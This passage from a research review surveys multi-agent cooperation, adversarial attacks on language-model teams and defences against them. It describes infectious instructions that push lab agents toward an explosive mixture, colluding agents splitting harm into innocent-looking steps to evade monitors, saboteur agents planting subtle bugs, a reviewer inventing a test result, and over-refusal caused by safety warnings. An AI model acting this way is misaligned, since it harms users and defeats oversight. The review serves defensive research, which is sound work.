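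They also prove that better algorithms cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose player 1's policy belongs to a Nash equilibrium that leads to Bach, and player 2's belongs to one that leads to Stravinsky. Player 1 can earn at most 2 against player 2's policy, because if it could earn more, it would gain by leaving the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can earn at most 1, so neither gets more than it would have got by giving in. A policy that does better against partners with other principles cannot be part of such an equilibrium, and some partner can exploit it.

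### Shaping how a partner learns

An agent can also try to influence what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learner estimates how a change in its policy would affect its reward if its partner's policy stayed the same. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, also estimates how the change would affect the partner's next learning step, and how that step would affect the agent's own reward.

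In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, LOLA agents playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated even with partners from other training runs. In Bach or Stravinsky, different runs settled on different concerts, so agents that had done well with partners from their own run failed with partners from other runs. Identical training methods can therefore produce incompatible agents, even when no designer has given them a principle of fairness.

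Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation of why shaping leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version of the game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. They compare naive learners, which treat their partners as fixed, with learning-aware agents, which observe a partner over many games and try to maximize their total reward across those games.

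A learning-aware agent that trained against naive learners learned to extort them with a strategy similar to those of Press and Dyson, even if it started out always defecting. When two such agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The extortioners that ended up in mutual defection in the earlier result could not change their strategies. If both can learn, each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each has a reason to cooperate more.

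Cooperation also depends on the mix of agents in the training group. Groups that combined naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. With naive partners, a learning-aware agent can discover that its behaviour changes what others do later, which gives it a reason to stop always defecting. Learning-aware partners are harder to extort, so playing with them then moves the agent from extortion towards cooperation.

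The same two pressures can explain LOLA's results. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking one or more learning steps. When it simulates only a few, the simulated partner remains similar to the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner is in effect a naive learner, and both agents learn to extort and receive low rewards when they meet.

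Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in a more complex game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when the nearby river is clean. Each would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it temporarily. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. Although exploited, the naive partners still earned more than they did with agents from other training methods. When learning-aware agents from the mixed group met each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less.

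### From varied partners to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues' method needs some agents to learn quickly and others to learn slowly while observing the fast learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained a similar result without assigning these roles. Their agents use small neural networks that process the whole history of the current game. These networks can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Training then changes the parameters between games, so each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

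In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. The experimenters used two learning methods and repeated the training with 10 random seeds (different random starting conditions). A2C adjusts the policy directly from the rewards, while PPI trains a model to predict the game and uses those predictions to choose better actions. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

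Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. Because these varied so much, the agent learned to work out its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's parameters, so it could still adapt within a game but could not learn between games. A new agent that trained against it learned to extort it. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 and the A2C extortioner about 1.25, where mutual cooperation pays 1.
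3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion made the other cooperate more during the game, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

The last step was reliable only for PPI. A2C pairs initially moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Two ablations, experiments that remove part of the design, support the claim that adaptation matters. In one, the agents knew from the start of each game whether their partner was another learning agent or a particular fixed strategy, so they had no need to infer their partner's strategy during the game. In the other, the agents never trained against fixed strategies, so they encountered too little variety to learn how to make that inference. Both ablations ended in mutual defection.

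### Would hardening agents prevent this?

Making agents harder to exploit might block this route to cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' account, an agent abandons mutual defection because it can profit by extorting a partner that adapts. If no partner gave in to extortion, that profit would disappear. The ablations are consistent with this inference but do not test it, because they remove the conditions under which agents learn to adapt. A hardened agent might still adapt to fair partners and refuse only unfair terms. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues trained such an agent.

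The result would probably depend on the type of hardening. An agent that ignores what its partner does gives the partner no reason to cooperate, so a group of such agents would probably stay in mutual defection. Chen and Fu's unbending strategies make extortion unprofitable but still reward cooperation. If agents using these strategies joined the training group, the others might learn to cooperate without first learning to extort. An experimenter could test this by adding increasing numbers of them to Weis and colleagues' design and measuring how often the learning agents cooperate and how much a new extortioner can earn.

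Leaving agents easy to exploit can also harm them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models in which the shaping agent averaged 3.96 and its adapting opponent averaged 0.1, less than the opponent would have earned from mutual defection.

### Training against hostile partners

Adversarial training is a common way to make an agent more robust. The agent trains against an adversary that is rewarded for lowering the agent's score, and learns to correct the weaknesses the adversary finds. This works well in zero-sum games, but *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) shows that it can fail completely in cooperative ones.

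Suppose two players each choose one of two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they do not. One player can also cancel the meeting, in which case they each lose 1. An adversary in that role will always cancel. The other player then loses 1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be "rational", meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. Cancelling is never a best response, but going to either meeting place can be. The agent now learns that always going to the same place is risky. The most robust policy is to choose each place half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

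This guarantee can still reduce cooperation. A player that chooses at random averages 0.5 with every partner, including a copy of itself, while two players with the same fixed habit get 1. The loss comes from having to choose without information about the partner. An agent that can see where its partner is heading could follow it and get 1 whichever habit the partner has.

To keep adversaries rational, Lauffer and colleagues give each one a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary tries only to earn a high reward with the manipulator, which uses opponent shaping to steer the adversary towards a policy that exposes the victim's weaknesses. They tested this in a game where two players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour but cannot see each other's position. One kind of adversary minimises the victim's reward. Another looks for avoidable losses, where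 a different agent would do better than the victim with the same partner.

| How the agent trained | Reward at end of training | With a saboteur | With a rational adversary that minimises reward | With a rational adversary that seeks avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational reward-minimiser | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
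| Against a rational seeker of avoidable losses | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training produced an agent that could not play the game. Training against rational adversaries raised the reward from 0.16 to 0.72 or 0.84 against the adversary that seeks avoidable losses, but slightly lowered it against the one that minimises reward. These agents earned their training rewards while playing with adversaries, so the fall in training reward from 0.98 to 0.65 or 0.93 does not measure lost teamwork. None of the agents earned anything with a saboteur, since the task needs both players.

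The same method also found a weakness in an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent scored 240 with its training partner and 4.6 with an adversary that was still rational. The agent relied on the two cooks passing each other clockwise, but the adversary went the other way, so both kept waiting for the other to move.

Training can also make agents more adaptable. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, so that they would discover different ways of playing. With an ordinary algorithm, the agents scored 240 with their copies but 1.25 with each other, because each blocked the other's access to the plates. With a rationality requirement added, they scored 240 in both cases. In another kitchen, agents trained with this requirement worked almost perfectly with partners from every other method,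 while many agents trained by self-play scored close to zero with unfamiliar partners.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from restricting the adversary in a different way. The adversary could choose the agent's partners only from those produced by a generative model that had learned from many examples of cooperative play. The resulting agent cooperated better than agents from four other methods in both layouts tested. Its partner in these tests was a program that imitates human players, so the result does not show directly how well the agent would work with people.

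### Free-riders and attacks on teams

Adversarial training can also protect a group from free-riders, which benefit from others' work without contributing. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures the advantage of the most successful free-rider as a ratio that equals 1 if free-riding brings no advantage. The ratio was about 1.2–1.5 when cooperative agents trained against an exploiter that kept learning, compared with 1.8–2.2 when they trained against a fixed adversary.

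A lower ratio does not always mean the group is doing better. In tests with six agents, the ratio was 1.13–1.60 for a lone free-rider but fell towards 1 when two or more agents stopped cooperating. *Learning to Contest* explains that larger coalitions leave less cooperative gain to take. Free-riders would also have no advantage in a group where nobody cooperates, so the ratio needs to be read alongside a measure of what the whole group achieves.

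An attack can exploit cooperation in teams that share a single reward. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The attack first disrupts one unit, and then the units that respond. In one battle, the responding units were a healer, a guard and two units fighting the enemy that threatened the first victim. A team with ordinary training won without the attack, but under attack it lost the first victim because help did not arrive. A team that had trained under this attack reorganised and won. These examples come from individual battles, so they do not show how often the training helps or how it affects performance when there is no attack.

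In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams to keep working when coordination breaks down. They repeatedly divide a team into two groups, then attack it by hiding the information that tells one group most about the other and changing actions so that the groups can no longer coordinate. They report that the trained teams do better than teams from earlier methods, both under a range of attacks and when some members are missing. This training could teach agents to rely less on their teammates, which is useful when teammates fail but might make agents miss chances to cooperate when teammates are reliable.

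The largest of these studies suggests that cooperation and robustness often improve together. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, including control of robot hands, groups of drones, traffic lights and the voltage of a power grid. They varied the training settings and measured each team's reward under normal conditions and under 13 kinds of disturbance, from random noise to deliberate attacks on what agents observe or do. The teams that cooperated best under normal conditions also tended to be the most robust to mild disturbance. This correlation weakened as the disturbances grew more severe, so cooperation under normal conditions was a poor predictor of how a team would cope with a strong attack.

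Choosing the best training settings for each task improved cooperation by 53% and robustness by 35% on average. Many teams could therefore improve in both. For teams that used ERNIE, a method for robust training, the same settings improved cooperation by 89% and robustness by 66%. Those figures compare tuned ERNIE with default ERNIE, so they do not measure whether ERNIE itself helps or harms cooperation. The gains may also be overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they reported.

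These experiments measure the robustness of the team, meaning how much reward it still earns when something goes wrong. A team can score well even if one member is easy to mislead, because the others can compensate. Li and colleagues also found that robustness to small disturbances affecting every agent, such as slightly noisy information, did not carry over to a larger disturbance affecting only one, such as an attack on a single member. They therefore recommend testing both.

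## Experiments on language-model teams under attack

Owners of language-model agents seldom train the model themselves, so they usually make a team more robust by adding defences around the model, such as a warning in its instructions or a second model that checks its actions. To judge a defence, an experimenter has to attack the team with and without it, and also measure how well the team works when it is not under attack.

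### A malicious instruction in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven language-model agents. One managed the project, another operated the laboratory robot, and the other five had specialist roles. All seven could send messages and run Python code. At the start of each run, the manager received a legitimate assignment and then gave work to the others.

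After the team had processed two messages, the experimenters sent one of the five specialists, chosen at random, a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. They never targeted the manager, whose orders carry authority, or the robot engineer, who could have obeyed at once without involving anyone else. A run ended when an agent ordered the explosive mixture, when the agents stopped writing to each other, or when they reached a message limit. The experimenters measured robustness as the share of runs without an explosion.

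Peigné and colleagues call these instructions infectious because one agent can pass them to the next. The agents usually reworded them before passing them on. In one run without a defence, the first agent passed the instruction on as an urgent job, another agent suspended the normal project for it, and the manager told the robot engineer to get ready.

The experimenters tested four defences, each applied to all seven agents:

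- A passive safety instruction told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- An active safety instruction also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- An active vaccine was a false memory in which the agent had refused and also warned its colleagues.

None of the defences mentioned explosions. One planted memory, for example, was about a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address. The experimenters used each of 12 attack messages three times, giving 36 runs per combination of model and defence.

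A second experiment measured how willing agents were to cooperate. The experimenters took 30 agents from earlier runs without an attack, each with a history of seven messages, added a defence, and gave them six unusual but harmless requests. The table shows robustness in the first experiment, then the share of harmless requests that agents accepted in the second.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
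|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% / 92% | 72% / 80% | 67% / 88% | 94% / 97% | 81% / 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% / 64% | 100% / 29% | 100% / 43% | 94% / 64% | 92% / 63% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 81% / 98% | 94% / 68% | 92% / 74% | 78% / 97% | 97% / 97% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 81% / 92% | 100% / 26% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% / 92% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 78% | 50% / 91% | 86% / 91% |
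| Published average | 76.7% / 87.1% | 87.2% / 52.3% | 87.8% / 60.7% | 83.3% / 87.5% | 90.0% / 87.6% |

The acceptance averages differ slightly from the averages for the five models listed, probably because they include a sixth model that the paper counts in its description of the experiment but omits from its results.

On average, every defence raised robustness, from 76.7% to between 83.3% and 90.0%. Agents' acceptance of harmless requests fell from 87.1% to 52.3% with the passive safety instruction and to 60.7% with the active one, but stayed at about 87.5% with either vaccine.

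### Robustness without extra refusals

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the largest drop in acceptance of harmless requests, from 91.7% to 16.7% with the active instruction. None of its 36 runs with that instruction ended in an explosion. There were also no explosions with the passive vaccine, and acceptance stayed at 91.7%.

The trade-off is therefore not inevitable. The passive vaccine made agents more robust without lowering acceptance, so they seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One possible reason is that a memory contains an example, whereas a warning about suspicious messages does not explain what counts as suspicious, so an agent may treat anything unusual as a threat. Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation.

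Not every vaccine worked for every model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, whose laboratory still exploded in half of the runs, but the active vaccine raised its robustness to 86%. The safety instructions lowered both robustness and acceptance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a badly chosen defence can make a team both less safe and less helpful. Small differences in robustness mean little here, because a single run changes a model's score by 2.8 points.

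When one agent accepts a malicious instruction, the rest of the group does not always follow. In one run with active vaccines, the first target believed the instruction and passed it on, but its colleagues found the message suspicious, ignored it and warned the others. The defence worked because the agents communicated. Cutting off contact would have blocked the warnings as well as the malicious messages. The experiment did not measure how often vaccinated agents raise false alarms.

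These results come from one simulated workplace and from models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. The attacks were simple, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones already existed. The experimenters measured teamwork only indirectly, by whether agents accepted odd requests, and did not measure whether the laboratory completed its research. A team that stopped working altogether would have scored 100% for robustness.

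### Defences that check each action

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on newer models and measured how much work the teams completed. ORBIT is a software framework that lets a researcher change the attack, the defence or the team's structure while keeping everything else the same. In the most informative comparison, agents running GPT-5.4 repaired several faults in a shared software project. In one attack, a compromised agent hid security flaws among its repairs. In another, two agents colluded to introduce a flaw.

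The four defences work at different points:

- A warning in every agent's instructions describes the threat.
- A monitor, the small model GPT-5 Nano, rates each message or action for suspiciousness from 0 to 1 without seeing what came before. The system blocks anything rated 0.5 or higher.
- A guardian does the same job with the same small model, but also sees the agent's earlier messages.
- A dual-model design gives untrusted content, such as the output of a tool, to a model that cannot act. This model writes a summary for the model that can.

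Each percentage in the next table comes from 50 runs.

| Defence | Faults repaired when there is no attack | Success of one compromised agent | Success of two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 72% | 30% |
| Warning | 62.5% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 52.0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 57.5% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model design | 46.5% | 48% | 24% |

Only the dual-model design measurably reduced completed work. Hagag and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without it and found that it lowered the share of faults repaired by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). The summaries leave out information that the acting model needs, which reduces repairs whether or not anyone attacks.

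The monitor also mistakenly blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of the tasks without an attack. The agents learned that the system had blocked them and found another way to do the job, so wrong refusals caused some retries but little loss of finished work. Peigné and colleagues counted a single reply to each harmless request, so they could not tell whether a team would have recovered from a refusal.

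The monitor's threshold still trades safety against false alarms. When Hagag and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, wrongly blocked actions fell from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%. A lower threshold is easier to justify when agents can recover from a wrongly blocked action with little effort.

These checks may reduce performance even though no measurable reduction was found. The confidence interval for the monitor's effect on repairs runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2. In a separate web-browsing test, Qwen3-235B completed 94% of harmless tasks without a defence, 85% with the monitor and 83% with the guardian. With only 52 tasks per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

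### Why colluding agents escape

The monitor and the guardian each cut the success of a single compromised agent by 60 points, but neither measurably reduced collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that a single compromised agent has to do something suspicious, while colluding agents can divide the harm into steps that each look innocent. For example, one agent might add a function that runs any text as a command, and another might later pass a visitor's text to that function. Either change could be part of a legitimate repair, but together they let a visitor run commands on the system.

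The guardian's memory does not solve this problem because it keeps a separate history for each agent. The guardian can compare an agent's latest action with that agent's earlier ones, but not with what that agent's partner is doing. A judge that saw the whole team's work might notice the combination, but Hagag and colleagues did not test one. The detection criteria they list for the monitor and guardian describe injected instructions and compromised agents, not collusion, so a judge told to look for collusion might do better even without seeing the whole team's work.

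The warning failed for a different reason. It instructs honest agents to be careful, but the attackers have their own instructions to cause harm. The same kind of warning worked against misuse, where the agents are honest and a user asks for something harmful. In the browsing test, it cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-235B carried out from 36% to 7%. The dual-model design may interfere with collusion by removing notes that agents leave for each other in files, but its 6-point effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

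Collusion does not always benefit the colluders. In a task-allocation scenario, three quarters of the agents formed a secret coalition, but its members earned no more than the others in any team structure tested, so a defence had no advantage to remove. Hagag and colleagues also note that their attacks followed fixed templates, so the defences would probably be less effective against an attacker who adapts.

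### Correcting a saboteur's work

A team can also accept a harmful contribution and repair it later. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one faulty agent into each of six team designs running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a senior agent sees answers from several others. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where all members talk to each other, and by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next.

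These differences may not come from structure alone. The experimenters tested only two designs of each structure, and they tested one of the linear designs and one of the flat designs only on writing code, the task that faulty agents damaged most.

Huang and colleagues then added two kinds of correction. A "challenger" instruction told every agent to question the work it received, and an "inspector" agent checked and corrected messages between the others. In one linear team, a faulty agent had cut the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3. With both corrections, the team scored 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The corrections did not lower the team's score when no agent was faulty; it scored 76.8.

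Some teams did better when the experimenters inserted errors into their messages. In one case, an agent noticed the inserted error and asked another agent to fix it, and the second agent also fixed an older mistake that no agent had mentioned. But a code comment stating that a bug had been corrected misled agents in all six designs into accepting faulty code.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether linear teams are fragile because of their shape or because nobody corrects the work at the end. The experimenters built a software team in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer worked in turn on 164 short programming problems. In some runs, the engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs and misleading comments. The experimenters then added a reviewer, who reported faults, and a fixer, who repaired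 them. All the agents in a team ran the same model. The table shows the share of problems solved by teams using Qwen 3.5, with model size in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Honest engineer, no correction | Saboteur, no correction | Honest engineer, with correction | Saboteur, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
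| 4 | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| 27 | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

Without correction, the saboteur did the most damage in the team with the largest model, lowering the score by 53.7 points. The smallest model failed most problems anyway and was too weak to carry out the sabotage. With correction, the team with the largest model lost 0.6 points, because the same skill that helps a model insert a subtle bug also helps another copy find and repair it. A second family of models, Gemma 3, followed a similar pattern, but its largest loss without correction was 27.4 points and came at 12 billion parameters, not at its largest size of 27 billion.

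In the largest Qwen team, sabotage spoiled 88 problems that the honest team had solved, and only one remained unsolved after correction. In that case, the reviewer had found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase the program used to recognise faultless code, so the program skipped the repair. Most of the other failures among models with at least 9 billion parameters came from incomplete repairs, and the rest came from bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer could not run the code, and in one case it invented a successful test result.

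The results are better evidence of larger models' ability to sabotage than of their willingness to cause harm, because the saboteur's instructions described the bugs as a way to test the reviewers' skill. A model could follow these instructions without believing that it was harming anyone.

Correction has an advantage over the trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested, because a reviewer can judge the work without knowing which agents are reliable. But it depends on the reviewer and fixer being honest. McAllister and colleagues compromised only the engineer, used an attacker that did not adapt to the reviewer, and tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. They expect subtle bugs in large software projects to be harder to find than bugs in these short problems.

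### A cure that spreads between agents

Malicious content can also spread through what agents store. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) simulates 128 agents that chat about pictures in random pairs. In each pair, one agent chooses a picture from its album and asks a question about it, and the other answers and stores the picture in its own album. The attacker puts a specially altered picture into a few albums. This picture makes agents behave harmfully and makes them likely to choose it again and pass it on.

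If a share *p* of the agents is infected, the expected share after the next round is

*p* + ½*βp*(1 − *p*) − *γp*

Here *β* is the probability that an infected agent passes on the infection when it chooses the picture for a healthy partner, and *γ* is the probability that an infected agent recovers. The ½ is there because an infected agent chooses the picture in only half of its pairings with healthy agents. When *p* is small, the infection grows if *β* is more than twice *γ*. If 4 of the 128 agents start out infected, with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, the formula gives 51% infected after eight rounds. In the simulations without a defence, 47–55% were infected at round eight, depending on the attack.

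*Cowpox* (2025) introduced a defence that spreads in the same way. The defender releases a "cure" picture that agents are more likely to choose than the harmful one, so it gradually replaces the harmful one. The paper proves that every infected agent eventually returns to harmless behaviour. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, however, the harmful picture infected at least 94% of agents at some point during the run.

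Ma and colleagues object that the cure also makes agents more alike, because they keep choosing the cure picture as they once chose the harmful one. They measured this with entropy, which is zero if every agent chooses the same picture and rises as their choices vary more. Over 64 rounds, agents with the cure had 41–60% of the entropy of an unattacked system, compared with 27–29% for agents with no defence.

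The loss of variety is clearer in the pictures than in the conversations. With the cure, the conversations drifted in content from those of the unattacked system, but they differed from one another about as much as usual. The agents had no joint task, so the experiment does not show how much this loss would harm a team's work. It could matter in a team that relies on its members to examine different evidence.

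Ma and colleagues propose that each agent clean its own album. Before talking to others, an agent plays different characters in several simulated conversations. If the characters keep choosing the same picture and having similar conversations, the agent treats its album as infected. It then deletes the newest picture or searches the album in halves until it finds the harmful one. With this defence, the infection never reached more than 5.5% of agents over a whole run. With the main model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entropy of the agents' choices matched that of the unattacked system. With InternVL2-8B, it fell to 54%, compared with 18% for the cure.

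In a separate test with 1,000 agents, local cleaning deleted 97.7% of the harmful pictures but also 19.4% of the harmless ones. The simulated conversations roughly doubled the running time. The method also relies on infected agents becoming repetitive, so it might miss an attack that left their choices varied.

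## Experiments on persuasion and debate between language models

Agents can mislead each other without any attacker, because an honest agent can be confidently wrong. Researchers study this with multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again, often for more than one round. The group's answer is usually the most common final answer.

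In a debate, an agent may drop a right answer for another agent's wrong one, or keep a wrong answer when another agent has the right one. An agent that changes its answer less readily is less likely to make the first error but more likely to make the second.

### Training a model to resist or accept persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) ran an early controlled test of this trade-off in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. To produce training data, they generated a branching tree of possible conversations in which two small models discussed trivia questions. At each turn, the speaking model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, appeal to emotion, hold firm or give way.

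Each reply's score was 1 if it gave the right answer and 0 if not, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. A reply of only "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later. The experimenters then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Resist-only training used examples of keeping a right answer, accept-only training used examples of giving up a wrong one, and persuasion-balanced training used equal numbers of both.

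The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false claim over several rounds. In the challenge test, the experimenters replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last two columns come from conversations in which half of the messages argued against a right answer and half against a wrong one.

| Training | False claims adopted | Accuracy before and after a challenge | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
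|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, then 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2%, then 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9%, then 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only model was best at rejecting misinformation but accepted few good corrections. It also kept slightly fewer right answers than the untrained model, probably because it learned to refuse to answer in some training runs. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Resist-only training raised the share of right answers it kept from 27.1% to 54.7% but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 59.2% to 19.4%. With balanced training, it kept 61.7% of its right answers and corrected 60.2% of its wrong ones.

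Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted whether the 8B version of the balanced model would switch answers with about 96% accuracy, using the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the other agent's. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it considered more plausible. This form of discrimination works because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It offers less protection against a false answer that the model finds plausible.

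### Resistant models in teams

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. When neither had special training, the team's accuracy depended on which model answered first. Both gave their opening answers independently, so the model that went first was also the first to read and reply to its partner's answer. When the stronger model went first, the weaker one often persuaded it to abandon correct answers, and the team's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when the weaker model went first.

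Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of this difference and raised average team accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. On a set of commonsense questions, the untrained pair scored 78.5% when the weaker model went first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. After balanced training, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. Training helped mainly by preventing the lower accuracy seen when the stronger model went first. The untrained 70B model scored 73.1% on its own in the challenge test, which used questions from the same trivia collection, so the balanced team's 74.2% was only about what its stronger member could have scored alone.

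The resist-only 70B model disagreed with everything, sometimes refused to answer, and consistently lowered the team's accuracy. But it had also become less accurate than the 8B model when answering alone, so its team results do not show how a resistant model with its knowledge intact would perform.

### The resistance–receptivity frontier

Owners who cannot retrain a model have to rely on instructions. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested whether instructions can improve both a model's resistance and its receptivity. They used 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions with short written answers).

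Each model first answered every question alone. If its answer was right, the experimenters told it that four other AI assistants all gave the same wrong answer, and asked again. Resistance is the share of right answers the model kept. If its first answer was wrong, they told it that the four assistants all gave the right answer. Receptivity here is the share of wrong answers it changed to right ones. The experimenters simulated the assistants with a fixed script of remarks such as "I believe it is A", with no supporting argument.

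Without a defence, models adopted the wrong group's answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly, 54.8% of those on GPQA and 71.0% of those on SimpleQA. The MMLU rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. More accurate models switched less often, but larger ones did not. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for defending. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at answers that a model had kept against a single wrong assistant. Four wrong assistants still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

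They then compared six ways of reducing conformity, four from earlier work and two of their own:

- Devil's advocate makes one of the four assistants disagree with the rest by giving another wrong answer.
- Question distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts.
- Empowered persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection asks the model to reconsider the question on its merits.
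- Anchored reconsideration, which they designed, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
- Reasoning first, also theirs, asks the model to work through the question step by step before it answers.

Every method except the last makes the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The table gives resistance, then receptivity, averaged over the 23 models.

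| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.9% / 59.6% | 41.1% / 70.0% | 17.8% / 94.3% |
| Devil's advocate | 76.4% / 55.9% | 40.3% / 66.3% | 17.9% / 93.3% |
| Question distillation | 80.0% / 53.8% | 44.9% / 64.6% | 19.6% / 93.7% |
| Empowered persona | 79.4% / 50.1% | 49.1% / 59.2% | 23.2% / 87.9% |
| Reflection | 82.8% / 44.3% | 49.4% / 54.0% | 27.8% / 86.3% |
| Anchored reconsideration | 79.8% / 48.9% | 45.7% / 58.8% | 22.9% / 88.7% |
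| Reasoning first | 77.5% / 61.8% | 45.8% / 60.0% | 23.7% / 86.9% |

On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the five immediate-answer methods and the case with no defence lie close to a downward-sloping line, which accounts for 80–90% of the variation in resistance between them. Hussain and Nielbo call this a single frontier, meaning that an instruction can move a model along the line but does not give it more of both qualities. Along the line, each extra point of resistance comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity on MMLU and about one on SimpleQA.

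Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. Suppose an agent disagrees with a unanimous group on 100 questions like those in MMLU, and either the agent or the group is right each time. Reflection gains the right answer in 7.9% of the cases where the agent is right and loses it in 15.3% of the cases where the group is right, so it improves accuracy only if the agent is right at least 66 times. An agent that disagrees with four equally capable and independent agents will rarely be right that often, but it may be if an attacker controls the other four. As in the message-filter example, extra strictness helps only when enough of the input is bad.

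### The argument from epistemic vigilance

Hussain and Nielbo support their case with an argument from *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), in which Dan Sperber and colleagues discuss how people guard against misinformation. People depend on one another for much of what they know, so someone who became harder to persuade about everything would accept fewer falsehoods but also miss much that was worth learning.

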